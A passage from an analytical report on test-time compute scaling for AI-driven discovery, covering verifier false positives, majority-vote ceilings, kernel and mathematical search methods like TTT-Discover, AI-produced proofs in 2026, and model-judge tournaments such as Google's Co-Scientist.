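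The other option is to change the model so that p rises. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) tests this on competitive programming with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One version of the model generates practice problems related to the target problem, and another version learns to solve them. Each practice problem comes with a reference program, so a Python interpreter can check the answers. This training raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points without a verifier for the target problem. The gains didn't extend to problems for which the original model had almost no coverage. Practice made the model more likely to produce answers already within its range, but a discovery may need an answer outside that range.

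### False positives

Coverage takes no account of the verifier's mistakes. To include them, consider a system that keeps sampling until something passes the verifier. On each draw, let p be the probability that the candidate is correct and f the probability that it is wrong but passes anyway. For simplicity, assume every correct candidate passes. The system discards everything else and draws again, so only correct candidates and false positives can end the search. The one it returns is correct with probability

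p / (p + f)

With f at 0.5%, the results look like this:

| Chance of a correct candidate, p | Average draws until one passes | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 95% |
| 1% | 67 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 167 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 196 | 2% |

The sampling budget doesn't appear in the formula. On the hardest problem, the system stops after about 200 draws with an answer that is almost certainly wrong, so allowing it a million more would change nothing. To be right 90% of the time at p = 0.01%, it would need a verifier that accepts at most one false positive in 90,000 draws. A sound proof checker avoids this problem because its f is 0.

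A short trial can hide this limit completely. Iyengar derived the chance of success with a fixed budget of N samples, which in the notation here is

p / (p + f) × (1 − (1 − p − f)^N)

The verifier's errors matter more as the number of samples grows, so a test with only ten samples would make them look unimportant. With p = 1% and f = 0.5%, the success rate at ten samples is 9.4%, compared with 9.6% for a perfect verifier. At 100 samples the rates are 52% and 63%, and at 1,000 they are 67% and almost 100%.

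#### Verifiers that give a score

A verifier that gives a score offers a possible way out, because the user can demand a higher score before accepting a candidate. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this goes. For any threshold, let L be the fraction of correct candidates that pass divided by the fraction of wrong candidates that pass. The accuracy after selection is then

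L p / (L p + 1 − p)

A stricter threshold normally raises L, but L may level off. If p is 1% and L never gets above 100, accuracy can't get much above 50%. If L reaches 1,000, accuracy can reach 91%. Accuracy can reach 100% only if the verifier scores some correct candidates above every wrong one, or if L grows without limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that resampling and Best-of-N approach the same accuracy as the threshold gets stricter and N gets larger.

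They also proved that you generally can't predict results at large sampling budgets from results at small ones. Results at small budgets reflect how well the verifier rejects bad candidates, while results at large budgets depend on how it orders the few candidates it ranks highest. In their experiments on school maths, verifiers that performed similarly with few samples grew further apart in performance with more samples.

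Iyengar had more success by measuring the verifier's mistakes directly. The method uses a small set of problems with known answers to estimate how often the verifier accepts wrong candidates and rejects correct ones, then divides the budget between models, samples and checks. Across several tests, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible allocation, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one test. But open research problems have no known answers to calibrate on, so the verifier's error rate has to be estimated from easier problems, and that estimate may be too low.

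### How many samples are worth drawing?

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; revised March 2026) measured false positives in code. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks, with the few unit tests supplied for each task as the verifier. It then checked which passing programs really worked by running them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests.

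One task, for example, was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted every number to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed, but it failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

The models ranged from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to much weaker ones such as CodeGen and Vicuna. Each model made at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For several weak models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. Since the accuracy of passing programs, p/(p + f), doesn't depend on the budget, no amount of resampling against the same tests could bring these models level with GPT-4o.

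A strong model's mistakes may be harder to catch than a weak model's. Iyengar found that the fraction of wrong programs that pass the tests rises with the ability of the model that wrote them. A strong model's passing programs can still be correct more often, because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with. Suppose every correct program passes, and a strong model is wrong on 10% of attempts, with 30% of its wrong programs passing. False positives are then 3% of its attempts, and 97% of its passing programs are correct. If a weak model is wrong on 70% of attempts and only 10% of its wrong programs pass, false positives are 7% of its attempts, and 81% of its passing programs are correct.

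#### The cost of a wrong answer

Stroebl and colleagues then gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false positive. Even with computing treated as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

Extra attempts can do harm because each program the tests reject makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. A quarter of the wrong programs passed the tests. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it is 97%. On a hard task,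 each attempt has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a false positive, a wrong program that passes the tests. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, then with these numbers it is best to stop after two rejections.

The optimal number of attempts isn't low for every model. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, false positives increased more gradually, so many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

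These results are also limited as evidence about research agents, because the models are old and the tasks are simple functions of a few lines. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor unit tests, which made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis. The formula p/(p + f) applies to any task, but the figure of "fewer than ten attempts" applies only to these models, tests and costs. In a search for faster kernels, the team can run the winner through a slower, more thorough check before using it. A false positive then wastes only one extra check, so thousands of attempts may be reasonable. If the only thorough check is a full-scale training run, each false positive wastes a large amount of compute.

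### Voting and correlated errors

Without a verifier, researchers usually choose an answer by majority vote. Brown and colleagues found that voting soon gains little from more samples. On MATH problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 79.8% to 95.3%. The success rate of common selection methods, including voting, rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%.

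In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) explain this with what they call the modal ceiling. As the number of samples grows, a vote converges on the model's most common answer to each problem, so its accuracy can't settle above the fraction of problems for which that answer is correct. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time. If its other answers are scattered over many different mistakes, a large vote will almost always pick the correct answer. But if 40% of its answers are the same mistake, the vote will almost always pick that mistake, even though one random sample would be right 30% of the time.

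In 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, a very small Llama model reached 88% coverage, meaning it solved 88% of the problems at least once. Voting, which picks the most common answer, was right on only 45%, and its results had mostly settled by about 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on just 20% of the problems, so much of the vote's success came from problems where the wrong answers were scattered and the right one could win with less than half the votes.

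Bay and Yearick's other limit, the correlation ceiling, is about measurement. It bounds how precisely repeated attempts can estimate a model's average score on a benchmark. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, n attempts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In the sampling records they examined, ρ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at one problem were worth about two. This sounds drastic but has a simple cause. Ten thousand attempts reveal almost exactly how hard that one problem is, and give no information about the others. A team that wants to know whether one research agent is better than another should therefore add problems instead of attempts.

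Neither ceiling limits coverage. Almost all of the correlation between attempts came from differences in problem difficulty. For a fixed problem, the correlation was about 0.0007, close to the independence that the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes. Despite the paper's title, a search with an accurate verifier can keep benefiting from more samples.

#### Asking other models

Asking several models may not fix a mistake that one model keeps making. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 25 samples per question from each of five open models, on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including votes weighted by the models' stated confidence, but none consistently beat a single sample. On future events, every method did about as well as guessing.

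The models' mistakes were too similar to cancel out. On MATH questions that more than one model got wrong, the models settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes a model's output more random, changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. The models even tended to agree when they had to choose one of four letters after reading a string of random characters, a task with no correct answer. Wrong answers can vary more on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no questions, where only one wrong answer is possible.

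Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. Iyengar found that about a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems fooled at least six out of eight judges. Asking a judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict can then reduce the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer on 80% of calls. It accepts the 30% of wrong answers that are persuasive on 60% of calls, and always rejects the rest. If one candidate in ten is correct, then 33% of the answers accepted after a single call are correct. After a majority vote over many calls, the judge accepts every correct answer but also every persuasive wrong one, so only 27% of the accepted answers are correct. In general, repeated judging lowers the achievable accuracy when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on the MATH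 problems, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Does better verification move the limit?

The obvious way to raise p/(p + f) is to reduce f. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, did this by using far more compute for verification. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each question and check each solution up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a formal-looking proof and searched it for errors. When the top solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them directly, since the point where two solutions diverge is a good place to look for a mistake.

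The results on 15 questions from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, were:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 |
| Most common of 200 answers | 4 |
| Best of 200 after repeated checking | 8 |
| At least one correct answer among the 200 | 11 |

On one of these questions, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one solution was correct. A vote would have chosen the wrong answer, but the checks gave the correct solution an average score of 0.98, against 0.76 for the highest-scoring wrong answer. So by checking its own solutions, a model can get well above the maximum accuracy of voting without outside help.

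Voting missed seven questions that had a correct answer among the samples, and better checking recovered four of them. Checking couldn't help with another four questions, where none of the 200 samples was correct, because it can only select from the answers already sampled.

This result is much better than the verifier's error rates would suggest. On another set of AIME questions, it accepted about 7% of the wrong solutions and rejected about 7% of the correct ones. With one correct solution in 200, picking at random from the accepted solutions would be right only about 6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues did better by choosing the solution with the highest score, since the verifier was evidently more reliable at the highest scores than at its usual threshold for acceptance. This fits Dorner and colleagues' result that how well a verifier ranks the top-scoring solutions determines what a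 large sampling budget can achieve.

Zhao and colleagues also found that, on questions with at least one correct solution, the verifier became more accurate as the pool grew, even though extra candidates should give it more chances to go wrong. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with a clear and complete argument. The simple model with constant p and f leaves this out, since it treats all correct candidates as equally easy to recognise.

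The evidence is still thin, because the scores come from single runs and a gain from four to eight of 15 AIME questions could shrink on a larger test. On a set of Olympiad problems, checking scored 22.7%, slightly below the 25% for voting, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the unusual format of the questions. The full procedure would cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates early reduced this to $200, and using a cheaper model for the checks reduced it to $12, though the system then solved seven AIME questions instead of eight.

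Models were also poor at checking solutions without such an elaborate procedure. Zhao and colleagues built a small benchmark of correct and incorrect solutions from cases that were hard for their search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 22.5% of the wrong solutions, GPT-4o 31% and o1-preview 69%. These models are from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the wide range shows how much f can depend on the verifier.

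A stronger model would usually make a better verifier, but then it might be simpler to have that model solve the problem. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared these options on questions about videos. Checking candidates was worth its cost only when voting still left room for improvement and the verifier was both clearly stronger than the model that wrote the candidates and from a different model family. In some of the other cases, the verifier was more accurate and cheaper when it answered the question without reading the candidates. The choice doesn't arise for tasks like writing a fast kernel, where the verifier is a program that can measure the kernel's speed but can't write one.

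## Does a larger search budget pay when a program can score the results?

A larger search budget should help with writing faster kernels, because a computer can easily time thousands of candidates and even a small improvement shows up in the score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by giving different search methods the same number of attempts with the same model, OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b. TTT-Discover, which trains the model during the search, made 50 rounds of 512 attempts. Best-of-N made all 25,600 attempts independently and kept the best one.

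A run of TTT-Discover costs about $500, or 2 cents per attempt. That covers roughly 410 million tokens of output (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the prompts and the training, but not testing the candidates. The comparison with Best-of-N also slightly favours TTT-Discover, because both make the same number of attempts but only TTT-Discover spends money on training.

### Faster kernels

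On Nvidia's H100 AI chip, the fastest of the 25,600 independent kernels took 5,390 microseconds. The best human entry in the competition took 1,371, and the fifth-placed entry took 4,233. The best kernel from TTT-Discover took 1,161. TTT-Discover's search timed kernels only on the H100, but this kernel also beat the best human entries on three other chips, cutting the running time by 51% on Nvidia's A100, 12% on the B200 and 38% on AMD's MI300X.

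To find out where the gain came from, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reran the search with parts removed or replaced. They used their own timer for these runs, so the times differ slightly from the competition's.

| How the search picks a starting kernel | How it trains the model | Best time on an H100 (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Always from scratch | No training (Best-of-N) | 5,352 |
| Always from scratch | For average reward | 5,329 |
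| Always from scratch | Entropic objective | 5,274 |
| PUCT | No training | 2,061 |
| PUCT | For average reward | 1,986 |
| PUCT | Entropic objective, fixed β | 1,484 |
| Usually the fastest so far | Entropic objective | 1,329 |
| PUCT | Entropic objective (full TTT-Discover) | 1,203 |

Training barely helped when every attempt started from scratch. Reusing earlier kernels without training cut the best time by 61%, but the search then stalled at 2,061 microseconds, much slower than the human record. Adding ordinary training for average reward improved that time by only 4%. The two versions that beat the human record combined reuse with the entropic objective, which favours the best results over the average.

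Each row is a single run, so luck could explain the smaller differences, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions. Luck is less likely to explain the effect of reuse, because all three runs without it ended above 5,200 microseconds and all five runs with it ended below 2,100.

More attempts can also stop improving the results. In the run with reuse but no training, the best and average scores both levelled off, so another 25,600 attempts would probably have gained little.

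### A problem where sampling was enough

Erdős' minimum overlap problem, posed in 1955, is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B, so that the most frequent difference between a number in A and a number in B (A minus B) occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, choosing A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice. Choosing A = {1, 4} and B = {2, 3} is better because each difference occurs only once.

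As n grows, the smallest possible value of the largest count approaches c × n, for a constant c that nobody knows exactly. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians had shown that c lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. A step function describing how densely A fills each stretch of the range gives an upper bound on c. A program can calculate this bound from the function, and smaller upper bounds are better.

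Yuksekgonul and colleagues also worked on two autocorrelation inequalities, which concern the shape of the curve produced by convolving a function with itself. They again used step functions to prove the bounds.

| Method | Model | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | None | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
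| AlphaEvolve, best result | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Best-of-25,600 | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover | Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |

On the Erdős problem, independent sampling beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve. It used a newer model than AlphaEvolve, so the result doesn't show that sampling is the better method. All of the gains on this problem are small. TTT-Discover made the largest, closing less than 3% of the gap between the human upper bound and the lower bound, and sampling achieved about two fifths of that improvement.

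Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the success of sampling surprising and don't explain it. Judging from how they set up the tasks, one likely reason is that what counts as an attempt differs between them. In the kernel task, an attempt is a finished kernel. The fastest kernels merged many small operations to reduce memory traffic, switched to 16-bit numbers and used an existing library for the heaviest multiplication. A model starting from scratch would have to get all of this right in one response. In the Erdős task, an attempt is a Python program that can spend ten minutes improving a step function, so even a single independent attempt could include a long series of refinements. TTT-Discover's winning program used gradient descent and random changes to improve the function.

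This can't be the whole explanation, because programs for the first autocorrelation inequality had the same ten minutes and sampling still fell short of the human record. TTT-Discover's progress on that problem suggests a reason. It got down to about 1.510 with gradient methods, then to about 1.504 with linear programming, a standard way of optimising under constraints. It finally broke the record by concentrating on the constraints closest to their limits. Sampling ended at 1.51004, almost exactly where the gradient methods had stopped. It may have found the gradient approach many times and never reached the later ones, while the Erdős problem may have needed only one good approach. This is a guess, because there are so few problems to compare.

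### Tasks where the search set no record

TTT-Discover beat Best-of-25,600 on every task for which Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported both. It did not always beat the existing record, though. On the second autocorrelation inequality, its result was slightly worse than AlphaEvolve's, which used a step function with 50,000 pieces.

TTT-Discover also failed to set a record in a second kernel competition, MLA-Decode, for part of the software that runs DeepSeek's models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed the kernels on three machines with AMD's MI300X chip. TTT-Discover's kernel averaged 1,669, 1,706 and 1,671 microseconds, while the best human kernel averaged 1,654, 1,689 and 1,669. Best-of-25,600 took about 2,300. The search had timed its candidates on Nvidia chips because AMD chips weren't available in large numbers. This may have hurt the results, although the kernel from the first competition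 transferred well to the same AMD chip. The kernels also relied mostly on PyTorch's automatic compiler, with little hand-written low-level code, which may have limited how far they could improve.

Some problems may have no room left for improvement, so a larger search budget would not help. One circle-packing task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover all reached 2.635983. Since three different systems reached the same sum to six decimal places, they have probably found the best arrangement or one very close to it.

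Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested TTT-Discover on two past AtCoder contests, in which programmers write algorithms for optimisation problems. It would have narrowly won both. In the first it scored 567,062 points, against 566,997 for the best human. In the second it scored 848.41 million, against 848.37 million for ALE-Agent, an earlier AI system. Best-of-25,600 would have come fourth in the first contest but scored 9% less than the best human in the second. The search for the first contest started from a program that would already have placed fifth, while the search for the second started from scratch, which may explain the difference.

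Search can produce a large gain without training. On one dataset in the gene-measurement task, where TTT-Discover raised the best score from 0.64 to 0.71, OpenEvolve reached 0.70 without training, and best-of-25,600 scored 0.62. OpenEvolve also beat independent sampling on both autocorrelation inequalities, but did worse on the Erdős problem. These results probably understate OpenEvolve's ability, because the length limit cut off many of its responses.

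### Smaller models and lasting gains

A better search can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B beat independent samples from gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters, on both autocorrelation inequalities. On the Erdős problem, it did worse than those samples and didn't reach the human record.

*ThetaEvolve* also reports records from an 8-billion-parameter model. Across two models and four problems, its evolutionary search consistently did better with reinforcement learning than without it. On the first autocorrelation inequality, its result depended heavily on the starting point. It reached 1.50681 from scratch. When it started from AlphaEvolve's construction, it improved the value from 1.50317 to 1.50314 with a very similar step function. The full TTT-Discover run started from scratch and found a different construction that beat all of these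 results.

With similar small models, TTT-Discover did better than ThetaEvolve on the first inequality (1.50525 to 1.50681, where lower is better) and barely better on the second (0.9472 to 0.9468, where higher is better). It also made fewer attempts, 25,600 against about 33,000. Yuksekgonul and colleagues credit their training objective and their rule for choosing what to reuse, but the systems differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

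What a model learns in one search can also help with other problems. Models trained with ThetaEvolve made faster progress on problems they had not trained on. Ye and colleagues trained models on the histories of successful searches, and these models found solutions to new problems that the original models had failed to find. This matters for the software feedback loop because each search could reduce the compute needed for later ones. The evidence comes from optimisation problems with fast scoring programs, so it may not carry over to the rest of AI research.

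### How to divide a larger budget

A team with a larger budget has to decide whether to run more searches side by side, let each one continue for longer, or test more candidates at each step. SimpleTES, the system that Ye and colleagues built, treats these as three separate settings. It runs C searches in parallel for L steps each. At every step it generates K candidates and continues from the best of them, so the total number of candidates is

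C × L × K

For example, 4 searches with 10 steps and 40 candidates per step would use 1,600 candidates.

Ye and colleagues applied SimpleTES to 21 problems in six fields, using OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. It outperformed stronger models and more elaborate search systems. It more than doubled the speed of a widely used algorithm for LASSO, a statistical method that picks out the variables that matter for a prediction, and cut the extra operations needed to run quantum circuits on real hardware by 24.5%. BestHub's *Open‑Source Models Dominate 21 Scientific Discovery Tasks with SimpleTES* gives SimpleTES's Erdős result as 0.380868, slightly better than TTT-Discover's. According to BestHub, the approach depends on fast, reliable scoring, and people still have to set C, L and K by hand.

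The best way to split a search budget between parallel candidates and successive revisions depends on the budget's size. In *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models to find equations that fit scientific data, with budgets of 1 to 128 candidates. They varied the search's width, which is the number of candidates per round. With a budget of 128, a width of 128 is Best-of-N, and a width of 1 is a single chain of 128 revisions. A width in between did better than either extreme, and the best width generally grew with the budget. A moderate width also takes less time than a single chain, since a search with 16 candidates per round finishes in 8 rounds.

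Once the width was right, the rule for choosing which candidates to keep or expand made much less difference. Similarly, in the kernel experiment, reusing earlier kernels at all mattered far more than whether PUCT or a simpler rule picked them. Lin and colleagues mainly compared how well the equations fitted the data used for scoring during the search, so their results are weaker evidence about which equations would predict new data.

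*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compared repeated refinement with independent sampling for the same number of tokens. Refinement could do better, but the best way to organise it depended on the combination of task and model. Part of a larger budget may therefore be needed to find the right settings.

A team can also get more from the same budget by choosing more carefully which candidates to test. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) limited the information given to the model when it generated candidates and used past experience to select among them. Adding this method to SimpleTES raised the final score on all five tasks tried, and the search needed fewer tests to pass the original system's final score.

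Returns usually diminish as a search approaches the record. *HarnessTTT* (2026) describes a system that improves the instructions and tools around a model in successive rounds. On the Erdős problem, the best bound fell from 0.38543 to 0.38114 in the first round, but only to 0.38096 by round 14. The final round produced the program that beat the human record, with a bound of 0.380902. This late gain of less than 0.0001 was much smaller than the first round's, but it counted as a discovery because it beat the record.

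### Luck and the choice of score

Two searches with the same settings can produce very different results. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used language models to design solvers for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. They measured each solver by the largest problem size at which it solved more than half of 100 test cases within a fixed budget. The starting solver reached 453 variables. After 166 new designs, one search reached 2,560 variables, and another with the same settings reached 640.

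A fourfold difference between identical runs is a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence, since most comparisons of search methods use only one run per method. Because runs vary this much, a team with a larger budget could benefit from running several complete searches and keeping the best result, as Best-of-N does with single attempts.

The choice of score mattered too. Both of those searches used a score that predicted how solvers would perform on large problems. When Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra instead scored solvers by how often they solved problems with 320 variables, none of 62 new designs improved on the starting solver's 453. A solver can do well on small problems and still slow down badly on large ones, so extra computing can raise the score without making solvers better at large problems.

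*The Little Scientist* (2026) compared agents that repeatedly revised their work with independent draws, using a score that took little compute during the search and a fuller evaluation afterwards. On the search score, all ten runs of one kind of revising agent matched or beat the expected best of 15 draws. On the fuller evaluation, that agent's best result scored 0.8740 and the best independent draw scored 0.8757. Revision made good results more reliable but didn't improve the best one. In a run of another agent, the score on the fuller evaluation rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 while the search score kept rising.

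### Proofs with exact checking

A proof checker avoids this problem, but it only accepts or rejects a proof, so a search can't work towards one through small gains in score, as it can towards a faster kernel. Even so, AI systems proved some of the best-known open mathematical conjectures in late 2026.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, some with proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). This uses computing very differently from a search that generates and scores thousands of candidates.

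One example concerns how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours aren't enough. OpenAI's proof that five aren't enough shows that any valid five-colouring could be turned into one with a certain kind of regularity, and that no such regular colouring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected the proof to come from a clever search for a larger network, but a search that scored networks of points would never have produced this argument, however large its budget.

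#### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 other researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the minimum to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models settled the question in two months. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. Several mathematicians then found other proofs and extended the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) wrote out an algorithm. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

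For every n of at least 2, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the standard method. The proof is by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, it could be used to repeatedly compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows.

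The Lean proof establishes the exponent of 9/4 for methods that use addition, subtraction and multiplication. The written proof also covers division. Formal checking matters here because OpenAI has had to withdraw three manuscripts without Lean proofs after someone found a sign error. It also makes proofs usable when they are too long for any referee to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Anthropic's models proved the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

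#### Minimum spanning trees

People can also check the results. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes a passage in which they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the result carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

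Neither discovery will do much to speed up AI software directly. Maier explains that the matrix result concerns how the number of operations grows for very large matrices and doesn't change practical computing. The best earlier spanning-tree algorithm was already so close to linear time that the practical difference is small. AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to one multiplication kernel was more useful for AI development because it saved computation immediately. The proofs matter more as evidence that models can find ideas that researchers had missed for decades.

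#### How much computing the proofs used

The published figures for thinking time are surprisingly low. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This average doesn't include the November lower bound for matrix multiplication. For the spanning-tree algorithm, Khanna and colleagues mention only that they ran the model on a mix of its Ultra and Max effort settings.

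Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* relays a similar figure, $2,000, for ten earlier proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026. It is unclear whether that covers all ten proofs or each one. Either way, the cost per proof is within a factor of four of the $500 cost of one TTT-Discover run.

A model writing a single stream of text at 50 tokens per second produces 540,000 tokens in three hours. A TTT-Discover run produces several hundred times as many. The comparison is rough, because a Pro model may run several streams at once and a token from a larger model takes more compute to produce. Still, it suggests that one long line of reasoning from a strong model can succeed where thousands of separate attempts by a weaker model failed.

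The cost of a successful proof also leaves out failed attempts. If a model solved one in ten of the problems it tried, at three hours per attempt, each solution would take an average of 30 hours, counting the failures. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying the company had also tried other major problems without success. Brown added that it hadn't spent much on each problem and could use much more test-time compute.

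The benefit of further spending depends on the success rate on each unsolved problem. In *understanding llm math capabilities via search*, Rybin estimates that an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Pro, solved minor open problems on 0.4% of single attempts. That average doesn't show whether more attempts would help, because a few easy problems could account for all the successes.

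## Does it pay for hypotheses that no program can score?

A program can measure how fast a kernel runs, but testing whether a skin-cancer drug also works against leukaemia requires someone to grow the cells and add the drug. A search can produce thousands of such hypotheses, so it needs a cheaper substitute for the experiment to choose which to keep. Most systems use a language model as the judge. A larger budget is then worthwhile only if the extra hypotheses differ from the earlier ones and the ones the judge ranks highest hold up when people test them.

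### Model judges

A model can score each candidate separately or several together in one prompt. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) notes that a system can also repeat the scoring and combine the results, which takes M × N calls if it scores N candidates separately M times. The other common method is to show the model two candidates and ask which is better.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found that language models judged papers better when asked to compare pairs than when asked for scores. They tested the models on 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The models were poor at predicting a paper's score or whether the conference had accepted it. But when shown one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o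 61.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Comparing every pair among 200 ideas would take 19,900 comparisons. Si and colleagues used a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess. In each round, the judge compares each idea with another that has a similar number of points, and the one it prefers gains a point. Five rounds with 200 ideas take only 500 comparisons. But if the judge is right 71.4% of the time, independently in each round, the best idea has a 19% chance of winning all five.

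Extra rounds helped the judge more with rejecting bad papers than with finding good ones. After one round on the ICLR papers, the ten top-ranked papers had an average human review score of 6.28 and the bottom ten 5.72. After five rounds, the averages were 6.42 and 4.69. A sixth round made both slightly worse. A search for discoveries depends on the top of the ranking, where the four extra rounds gained 0.14 points. With only ten papers in each group, some of these changes may be chance.

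Model judges may also undervalue novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and emphasize novelty less than expert reviews do. A judge with this bias would tend to prefer sound but familiar ideas, no matter how many rounds it ran.

### The tournament in Google's Co-Scientist

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system that feeds the results of a tournament back into the search. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that could treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. A supervisor agent then divides the work among specialised agents, all based on Gemini. One cycle runs roughly as follows:

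1. The Generation agent proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. One hypothesis might be that a particular melanoma drug would stop leukaemia cells from growing.
2. The Reflection agent criticises each hypothesis and searches the web for relevant evidence. In tests, access to search kept the system from inventing hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible.
3. The Proximity agent estimates how closely the hypotheses are related.
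4. The Ranking agent compares two hypotheses through a simulated scientific debate and picks a winner. The debate format improved the ranking and reduced positional bias, a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt.
5. The system updates the ratings of both hypotheses.
6. The Evolution agent refines hypotheses, and the Meta-review agent gives the other agents an overview of what has been winning and losing. The new versions then enter the tournament.

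The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

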